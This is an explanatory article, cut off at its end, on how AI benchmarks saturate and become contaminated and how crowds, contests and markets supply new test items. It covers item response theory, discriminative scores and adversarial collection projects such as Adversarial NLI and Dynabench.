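# Crowdsourced and market-based tests and failure catalogues for AI models

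## Why outsiders are asked to write tests for AI models

Developers and researchers compare AI models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that give every model a score. The researchers' own staff write some of the questions, and outsiders such as paid workers, contestants competing for a prize, or traders in a market write others. Researchers also use collected records of AI failures. They turn to outsiders mainly because benchmarks stop being useful, often within a year or two, and need replacing.

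### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a test question and the rule for marking its answer. The answer recorded as correct is the item's answer key. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a simple case. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives a problem and the type of answer required, often a whole number. It can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero.

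Other tasks have no single right answer to compare against. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, gives the model a bug report and a codebase and asks it to write a fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a program then runs a set of software tests on the fixed code, and the model passes only if all of them succeed. In principle, many different fixes can pass.

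### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The hardest part of FrontierMath became saturated in fourteen months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because older mathematics tests could hardly distinguish the leading models any more. More than 60 mathematicians wrote unpublished problems for it, and the leading models solved under 2% of them, according to 量子位 (QbitAI)'s *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder tier, Tier 4, with 50 problems. Most of the writers were mathematics professors and postdocs, who each did several weeks of research and then turned the result into a question that a program could mark. The best score at launch was about 5%, though Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows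 AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put it at 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini, with most other leading models at zero. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a run in which GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in the original. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected set and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. The jump from 38% to 75% therefore reflects both better models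 and corrected questions.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% by OpenAI's own figure, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 of the 43 problems that are not public, so 97.6% is consistent with missing one problem. Astra solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

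OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which may have given its models an advantage. In the original Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions. The published comparisons give no consistent sign that this access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI has every problem but not every solution, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI had earlier reported that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. None of these figures concerns Astra, so it remains unclear whether access helped that model.

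Epoch AI's verdict rests on every problem having fallen at least once. A stricter definition looks at the gaps between models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by the uncertainty that comes from having only n items:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

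Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, exp(−R²), runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the top scores bunch together. They treat 0.7 or above as high. Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%. The uncertainty SE is then about 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84. If the fifth-best model scored 70% instead, the index would be 0.03.

By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The exact count should be treated with some caution because it depends on the formula for uncertainty. The textbook formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that very large tests do not automatically look unsaturated. Dividing by n in the example above would cut the index from 0.84 to 0.03. When they divided by n on their own data, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18%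 stayed in the same band out of five. The index also measures only how closely scores are bunched, so five models all scoring about 30% would produce a high index too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since a better model could still pull ahead.

If every leading model passes a test that covers a skill well, the models may have the skill. But the saturated test no longer helps people choose between them, and its owners need harder items. Epoch AI has already moved to harder problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham, presents 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. They have no answer key, so a computer checks the model's proof instead. 量子位 reported that Astra had solved two of them by mid-September.

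### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises the model's score without improving its ability, much as a leaked exam paper does for students.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways benchmark material can get into a model's training data. Software that gathers training text from the web can pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its items. Developers may also tune a model on question-and-answer collections that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately add the items to get a better score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies does not solve this, because paraphrases and fragments of solutions remain. New benchmarks also spread quickly across repositories and forums, according to *LLM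 Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so a public test may not stay clean for long.

The clearest recent case is in a preprint, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which checked four public base models for leaked items from 20 benchmarks. A base model has had general training but not the later tuning that turns it into an assistant. Given a few solved examples and a new question, it tends to answer and then continue in the same format, inventing further questions. The researchers let the models continue and compared the output with the rest of the test. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in its input.

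ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a test of knowledge and common sense. In one run it wrote out four HumanEval problems in their original order, including a typo ("examble") from the source. Under the same procedure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of HumanEval and nothing from OpenBookQA.

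The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The lower score presumably understates ERNIE's ability, since it would have solved some of the leaked items anyway. The method also catches only word-for-word recitation, so a low leak rate doesn't prove that few items leaked.

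Hiding the marking rule offers less protection than one might expect. One task in the same preprint was to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers had Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model from another Chinese developer, list the instructions it had received, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden marking tests. They found possible cases of this kind on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the model's predecessor, though an automatic judge counted them.

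OpenAI found similar signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in that conclusion, because a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better than they are.

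The usual defence is to keep the test items secret. This protects against copying while they stay secret, but does little about saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. The evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though FrontierMath, whose problems were almost all private, fits the pattern.

### What outsiders are paid for

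People who run tests therefore need a steady supply of items that no model has seen and that at least some good models still get wrong. A small team soon runs short of time and expertise, as the weeks of work behind each Tier 4 problem suggest. OpenAI has asked industry and academia to help write private tests, and calls the work resource-intensive.

Outsiders also see things that a general test leaves out. In Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves*, a user chooses among four models for a particular job. The model with the best average confidently gets one awkward question from that job wrong, while a lower-ranked model gets it right. That question matters more to this user than the ranking. Gensyn sells market platforms, so it has an interest in calling fixed tests inadequate, but the example is still valid.

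The three ways of getting questions from outsiders differ in what they pay for.

- Crowd work pays for effort. A worker receives a fee for each item written or each hour worked, whether or not the item turns out to be a good one.
- Prize contests pay for the best entries. Many people submit, judges or a scoring formula rank the submissions, and most contestants get nothing.
- Markets pay for information that changes a forecast. Suppose traders put the chance that model A will beat model B on legal contracts at 60%. One trader has discovered a type of clause that A misreads, and moves the forecast down to 45%. If B wins, that trader earns money for having improved on the earlier forecast. If A wins, the trader loses.

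If someone writes fifty sound but easy questions, crowd work would pay for all fifty. A contest would probably pay for none, and neither would a market, because everyone already expected the models to answer them. But crowd workers know in advance what they will earn, which makes it easier to recruit them in large numbers. A scheme can also combine methods, for example by adding a bonus for hard items to a flat fee. In an ordinary market, someone who discovers something about a model earns money only by trading on it, whereas a recent variant, the evidence market, also pays for the test question.

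It is hard to say whether tests written by outsiders take longer to saturate. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks appeared more saturated, but they were also older, so the effect of crowdsourcing is hard to separate from the effect of age.

### Tests and failure catalogues

A test uses a sample of questions to estimate how well a model does a task. Its writers try to choose questions that represent the task, whether or not a model gets them right, and the score is supposed to hold for similar questions outside the test.

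A failure catalogue, by contrast, starts from failures that have already happened. It is a shared, maintained collection of failure records, each of which documents a case of an AI system going wrong in enough detail for others to examine it.

Failure catalogues and tests can answer different questions. If a catalogue has 200 records of chatbots inventing court rulings, a reader learns that this happens and what it looks like, but cannot tell whether it happens in one answer out of ten or one out of ten thousand, because nobody recorded the answers that were fine. A test of 1,000 representative legal questions gives a rate. If the model invents a ruling in 30 answers, the rate is about 3%, give or take one percentage point.

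A failure catalogue is better than a test at catching rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 50,000 uses, a test of 1,000 questions will miss it about 98% of the time. It can be added to the catalogue as long as one person runs into it and writes it down.

### How a failure becomes a test item

A good failure record already contains most of a test item, since it includes the input that caused trouble and the wrong output. Somebody still has to establish the right output, which becomes the answer key, and decide how to mark answers that differ in wording. Anyone can then put the same question to any other model. Developers can also use it on each new version of their own model as a regression test, which checks whether a known failure persists or has returned.

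Software engineers have long worked this way, and SWE-bench Verified borrows their practice, though its bugs are in ordinary programs, not in AI models. Each item began as a bug report that a programmer had resolved. The benchmark grades a model's fix with tests that fail on the faulty code and pass once the bug is gone, plus regression tests that check that the fix broke nothing else.

The conversion can go wrong. One item came from a repair that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library. The question describes only one of the bugs, but the marking tests cover all three, so OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and still fail.

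The results of a test built from failures also depend on how people collected those failures. If most of the records concern model A, A will do badly almost by construction, and model B may look better only because fewer people looked for its mistakes. A score on such a test is good evidence of whether particular known failures persist, but poor evidence of how often a model fails in general, unless somebody adds items chosen without regard to failure.

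## How to measure whether a question separates models

A question helps compare models only if they answer it differently. Even then, the difference may be due to luck or a mistake in the answer key. A discriminating question is one that better models tend to get right and weaker models tend to get wrong.

The share of models that answer a question correctly does not show whether it separates stronger models from weaker ones. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) compares two quiz questions. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but clear. "What is a capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the US state. Half of a group might get each question right, but those who name the founder of Tbilisi will mostly be the ones who know more history, while success on the other question depends on which Georgia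 they had in mind.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty and discrimination from the same answers. It comes from educational testing. A common version gives each item two parameters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P(correct) is the probability that a particular model answers a particular item correctly.
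- θ (theta) is the model's ability. It has no natural unit, so researchers usually set the average at 0 and the standard deviation at 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success.
- a is the item's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.
- exp is the exponential function, which here keeps the result between 0 and 1.

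To estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty and discrimination, researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program then searches for the values that make this table most probable.

Suppose model A has ability 0 and model B has ability 1, and two items both have difficulty 0.5.

| Discrimination | A succeeds | B succeeds | Gap |
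|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| a = 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 12 points |

The item with a = 2 says much more about which model is better. Statisticians express this as information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

At ability 0.5, P is 50% for both items, so the steep item carries 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information and the flat one carries 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a sixteenth as much. The uncertainty in a model's estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so reducing it to 0.2 requires 25 steep items or 400 flat ones.

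A steep item is informative only near its own difficulty. A model with ability 3 would get the steep item right 99% of the time, and at that ability the item provides only 0.03 units of information, slightly less than the flat item's 0.04. A test for strong models therefore needs items that are difficult as well as steep.

Multiple-choice questions add a complication, because even a model that knows nothing sometimes guesses correctly. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with a floor c and a ceiling d on the chance of success:

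P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If the steep item had four options, guessing would set a floor of 25%. With a ceiling of 100%, model A would get the item right 45% of the time and model B 80%, so the gap between them would shrink from 46 points to 35.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how well the simpler and more complex versions fit real results. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, letting discrimination vary between items reduced the misfit in all eleven languages, for example from 0.420 to 0.383 in English. Adding a floor for guessing reduced the English figure only to 0.381. The floor also made little difference on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

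Discrimination can also be negative, meaning weaker models do better on the item than stronger ones. This often points to a wrong answer key or confusing wording. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that if the same ability makes every item easier, models that succeed on one item should tend to succeed on the others. A sound item can still break this pattern if it needs a different skill from the rest of the test.

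The information formula squares the discrimination a, so an item with a = −2 appears as informative as one with a = 2. Anyone who ranks items by information has to check the sign first. Some researchers allow only positive values of a, and a faulty item then tends to get a value near zero.

### Choosing items to suit the model

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use the information formula to choose questions one at a time, as some computerised exams do for people. They first fitted the two-parameter version to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. Each new model starts with the same question. After each answer, the program estimates the model's ability and picks the unused question that carries the most information at that estimate. This is usually a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer.

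Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models, each saved at dozens of points during training. They checked whether a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 10 random items per benchmark and plain accuracy scores, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with item response theory cut the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the items adaptively cut it to 10.1. With 500 items, the advantage mostly disappeared, as the error was 8.3 places for the adaptive method and 9.1 for plain accuracy.

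The method also avoided most faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01.

These results partly answer a 2024 critique by Madaan and colleagues, who wrote of a "false promise" of item response theory after finding that short tests built with it made scores vary more from one training step to the next. Hofmann and colleagues found the same for fixed sets of items. On their measure of this variation, where lower is better, a fixed set of 100 items scored 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items and 6.1 for items chosen adaptively. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests.

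The evidence comes from models in training, most of them fairly small. The method also does not distinguish hard items from almost impossible ones if none of the 102 models solved them, because the program gives all unsolved items the same maximum difficulty. This limitation matters more for the strongest models. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newer models.

Item response theory can also show which parts of an existing test do little to separate models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found varied shortcomings in how well the benchmarks measured models. The researchers used the same items to build smaller tests that matched human preferences more closely.

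Questions written only to be hard may barely separate models. Within MMLU, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest average discrimination in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, which were relatively difficult subjects. High school government and politics had among the highest average discrimination.

### Few models, and similar ones

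The main objection to item response theory in this field is that there are too few models. School exams can have thousands of candidates, but a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models. A classical rule of thumb is that fitting the two-parameter version requires at least 200 test-takers.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that with 15 models, which is below that number, the two-parameter fit failed to settle after 333 rounds of calculation. It produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1, on a scale where most values normally lie between −3 and 3. A simpler version, which assumes that all items discriminate equally, did settle and preserved the models' ranking. But because of that assumption, it cannot identify discriminating items.

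Fifty models may not be enough either. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) fitted 140 models' answers to 100 mathematics problems, then repeated the fit with smaller groups. With 50 models, the estimates of difficulty and discrimination were unusable. One cause is that, in a small group, every above-average model may happen to get an item right and every below-average model may get it wrong. A steeper curve then always fits the answers better, so the estimate of discrimination, *a*, grows without limit. The paper proposes an alternative that also uses the length of a model's written reasoning, and it still gave valid estimates with 50 models.

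Estimates of model ability seem to be more reliable than estimates of question difficulty when the group of models is small. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) had 17 models grade students' short answers. The models' estimated abilities were highly stable when the answers were split into two halves, but the answers' estimated difficulties were noisier when the models were split into two halves. This is to be expected, because each model marks many answers but each answer has only 17 marks. A small group of models may therefore be enough to rank the models, but identifying good questions requires a larger one.

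Ten versions of the same base model may make nearly the same mistakes and so count for little more than one test-taker. Asking one model the same question ten times doesn't add test-takers either. Land and Bikel therefore left out near-duplicates, keeping 114 models in which no two patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. The most similar pair still had a correlation of 0.78.

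Similar items can also cause trouble, because item response theory assumes that once a model's ability is known, its success on one item gives no further information about its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail even when the model has no memory between questions. For example, if two legal questions depend on the same obscure statute, a model that knows the statute will probably get both right, whatever its general ability.

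Two models that both succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones will often agree, even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that accounting for item difficulty removes much of the apparent similarity between models. How much remains depends on which models and questions the researchers include.

In theory, an item's difficulty and discrimination don't depend on who took the test. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes this as an important advantage over older methods. It is safer not to rely on this when the test-takers are a few dozen related models. An item that separated last year's models well may separate this year's poorly, so its discrimination has to be estimated again.

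### A score for a handful of models

Comparisons often involve only a few models, and four, for example, is far too few for item response theory. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a proposal partly from Gensyn, suggests a much simpler discriminative score. The score is the number of models that fail an item divided by the number that succeed, or zero if none succeeds.

| Models that succeed, out of four | Models that fail | Discriminative score |
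|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can calculate this score without fitting a statistical model. It is highest when exactly one model succeeds, so it works well for finding questions that only one model can answer. It works less well for identifying a weak model, because a question that only one model gets wrong scores just 1/3, even though it separates that model from the other three. An even split scores only 1, although it separates four pairs of models, more than any other result.

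A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't depend on which models succeed. Suppose four models score 80%, 70%, 60% and 40% on the rest of the test, and another item has a wrong answer key. The three stronger models answer correctly and are marked wrong, while the weakest happens to give the answer in the key and is marked right. The item scores 3, the maximum. A good item that only the strongest model can solve would also score 3.

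With enough models, item response theory can flag the faulty item because its discrimination would be negative. An older and simpler check for four models is the correlation between success on the item and the score on the rest of the test, which is −0.88 for the faulty item and +0.68 for the excellent one. With so few models, such a correlation can arise by chance, so a negative value is a reason to check the item but doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

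Luck can also produce a high score. If all four models guess independently on a question with four options, exactly one will be right 42% of the time. The question then scores 3 even though it doesn't measure any difference between them.

Hossain and colleagues rely on a separate model judge to reject wrong, irrelevant and duplicate questions before they count. The score is therefore only as reliable as that judge. In an evidence market, where the score affects what the platform pays for a question, the judge's mistakes can also lead to wrong payments.

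### Comparing models with people

Sung and colleagues' AdvScore instead measures whether a question is harder for models than for people. This comparison matters most for adversarial collection, where people look for questions that a particular model gets wrong. A badly worded question can make a model fail, but people would fail it too, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to models.

To calculate AdvScore, Sung and colleagues have people and models answer the same questions, and fit the two-parameter version to all the answers together. They then take three steps for each question:

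1. They take the average ability of the people who are above average among people, and of the models that are above average among models. The margin μ is the first group's chance of answering correctly minus the second group's.
2. They divide the margin by 1 + δ, where δ measures how much the chance of success varies among the most skilled people. This lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous.
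3. They multiply the result by 1 + κ, where κ runs from 0 to 1 and measures discrimination.

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Sung and colleagues derive κ from the total area under the item's information curve. For the two-parameter version with positive discrimination, that area equals a, so κ = 1 − exp(−a). Suppose skilled people have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, skilled models have a 50% chance, and δ is 0.1. The question scores 0.51 if a = 2 and 0.38 if a = 0.5.

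A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions. Sung and colleagues used ten language models to compare four datasets. TrickMe contains quiz questions that people wrote to fool a model, and FM2 contains claims to check against facts. Bamboogle contains questions that take two steps to answer, such as what the capital of the second-largest US state is. AdvQA is the team's own collection of 182 questions from a writing competition.

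| Dataset | Margin μ | Discrimination κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Bamboogle separates test-takers as well as AdvQA does, but models beat people on it, so its score is negative. Multiplying by 1 + κ makes that score more negative, which is partly why Bamboogle comes last.

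The scores also fell as models improved. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four in 2020 but then declined sharply, and the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been below zero since 2022. AdvQA declined least. However, the same team designed both AdvQA and the score. The newest models in the comparison also date from 2024, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. The method needs answers from skilled people, which are expensive to collect and would be hard to get for research mathematics.

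### Separability and agreement of a whole test

Even when the items are good, a test may be too short or too noisy to tell similar models apart. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures for the test as a whole and applies them to Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 prompts that the paper's BenchBuilder software selected from users' conversations with chatbots. A model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the comparisons give an overall score.

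Separability is the share of model pairs that a test can tell apart with confidence. Li and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the judge's verdicts and recalculated each model's score for every sample. This gave a 95% confidence interval for each model, and a pair counts as separated if the two intervals do not overlap. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166 of the 190 possible pairs among 20 models, or 87.4%. Two older chatbot tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, separated 83.2% and 22.6%.

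Part of the gap arises because Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts and MT-Bench has 160, and more prompts give narrower intervals even if the prompts are no better. A fairer comparison used two sets of 250 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The set that BenchBuilder selected separated 86.7% of model pairs, and a random set separated 75.6%. These percentages also depend on the twenty models chosen, which ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2. Models of similar ability would be harder to separate with any test.

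A test can also separate models for the wrong reason. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 to write more detailed answers, its score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Adjusting for length and formatting removed the advantage.

They therefore also measure agreement with a reference ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. A pair of models counts as 1 if the test and the reference both separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The agreement score is the average over all pairs. Arena-Hard-Auto reached 90.9%, AlpacaEval 82.5% and MT-Bench 26.6%. When both the test and the reference were adjusted for style, Arena-Hard-Auto reached 98.6%.

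These percentages don't quite match the definition. Arena-Hard-Auto separated only 87.4% of the 190 pairs, so its average over all of them could not exceed 87.4%. Li and colleagues presumably left out pairs that Chatbot Arena does not separate.

An ordinary rank correlation can hide how much these tests differ in their ability to separate models. MT-Bench's ranking had an 89.9% correlation with Chatbot Arena's, close to Arena-Hard-Auto's 93.2%, although MT-Bench could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs. MT-Bench put the models in roughly the right order, but most of the gaps between neighbouring models were too small to trust.

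Li and colleagues add a Brier score, which measures how well a test's confidence matches the result. For each pair of models, they take the probability the test gives that one model is better, subtract the outcome (1 if that model is better, 0 if not), and square the difference. Lower scores are better. If the model is better, a test that gave it 90% scores 0.01 and one that gave it 60% scores 0.16. If the model is worse, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the more confident test is penalized more. Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.069, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. MT-Bench scored better than AlpacaEval even though it separated far fewer pairs.

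## Crowds as a source of test questions

In adversarial collection, researchers pay people to find questions that a particular model gets wrong. A writer sees a task, tries a question on a live model and sees its answer within seconds. If the model fails, other people check that the writer's answer is correct, and the writer earns a bonus. The confirmed questions go into a test, a training set or both.

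Crowds can also supply test questions without trying to trick a model. People ask chatbots for help with their own work and problems, and researchers can filter these requests to build a test.

### Beat the Machine

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), an early version of adversarial collection, challenged online workers to fool two models. One model flagged web pages with hate speech and the other flagged pages with adult content, so that advertisers could avoid them. Random checks rarely find the worst mistakes, because hate speech appears on fewer than 0.1% of web pages. If a model misses 5% of those pages, a checker has to read about 20,000 web pages to find one it missed.

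The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They received 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the model misclassified. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, judged what each page contained.

The rule took several attempts to get right. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for the human verdict and couldn't tell whether they were doing well, so the researchers began showing them the model's classification immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the model had flagged as hate speech, which were easy to find but of little interest. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the model was wrong. The researchers therefore split the job in two, one for offensive pages that the model passed as harmless and one for harmless pages that it flagged, so they could quickly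 reject submissions of the wrong kind.

Finally, they tied the bonus to the model's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a mistake the model made with nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one made at 75%. They also received a small bonus if the model was right but unsure. A developer can find uncertain cases without a crowd by sorting the model's outputs by confidence, but can't tell a confident mistake from a confident correct answer until a person checks it.

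The hate speech model misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, and the adult content model misclassified just over 25%. The usual method, which checks a sample spread evenly across the model's confidence levels, found errors in 9% and 16% of cases, respectively. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the model had classified as harmless with 100% confidence. These percentages describe how well the search worked, so they don't show how often either model fails on ordinary pages.

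### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, repeated the process over several rounds, each against a stronger model. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short text. One text in the collection explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. It became a test item as follows:

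1. A Mechanical Turk worker received the text and a target label, in this case "definitely incorrect".
2. The worker wrote a statement to fit the label: melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat.
3. The model classified the statement, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. Workers whose statement failed to fool the model could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Here the model wrongly labelled the statement as correct.
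4. The worker explained why the model might have gone wrong.
5. Two other people labelled the statement. If both had agreed with the writer, it would have passed at once. One agreed and the other chose "neither", so a third person decided, and sided with the writer.
6. Because the error was now confirmed, the worker earned a bonus on top of the standard fee.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained new models on the collected examples and had the crowd try to fool those. The test sets contained only confirmed errors, while the training sets also included statements the model had classified correctly. The first model was BERT, a language model from Google, and the later ones were versions of RoBERTa, Facebook's improved model of the same type.

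| Round | Target | Examples | Confirmed model errors | Average attempts per text | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 47,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 102,859 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

The slight rise in errors in round 3 is due to new kinds of text, such as news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia texts alone, the error rate fell again, to 6.9%, and the average number of attempts rose to 7.4.

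If the writers were equally skilled and the texts equally hard in each round, the falling error rate shows that the models improved. The falling rate also meant that each new test item took more work to find, and Nie and colleagues raised the pay from round to round.

Models can also learn the habits of individual writers instead of the task. Nie and colleagues therefore used some workers' statements only in the test. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds, scored 53.7% on the full test and 49.7% on the part these workers wrote, so learning writers' habits may have helped it a little.

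### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website for several tasks. Anyone could log in and try to fool a current model, and researchers could connect paid workers to the same system. The site showed which words had most influenced the model's answer, and other people checked the examples that had fooled the model.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed error rate |
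|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a text | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks, because the models and the web pages differed. The 33.2% in the first row presumably describes the newest round or an average of the rounds. It can't be the rate for all 170,294 examples, because nearly all of them came from Adversarial NLI, which had an overall error rate of only 9.5%.

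The four tasks used different crowds. For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues hired and trained analysts instead of paying casual workers, because the subject is complex. The analysts also made small edits to about half of their later entries so that the correct label changed, which showed where the model's boundary between hateful and other text lay. For the task of classifying texts as positive or negative, the team had some workers write sentences from scratch and others edit a real sentence from a review until it fooled the model. Editing gave more varied language.

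The method costs more than ordinary crowd work. A confirmed Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, two older NLI collections. The cost is higher partly because many attempts don't fool the model. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models improved, and predicted that expert linguists would become essential. They hoped the tests would last longer, which could make them cheaper in the long run.

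The Dynabench team ran the tasks itself at first. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) later let other researchers set up their own. A researcher writes a short configuration file, and the software generates the web pages and the system for running the models.

### Questions that stump machines but not people

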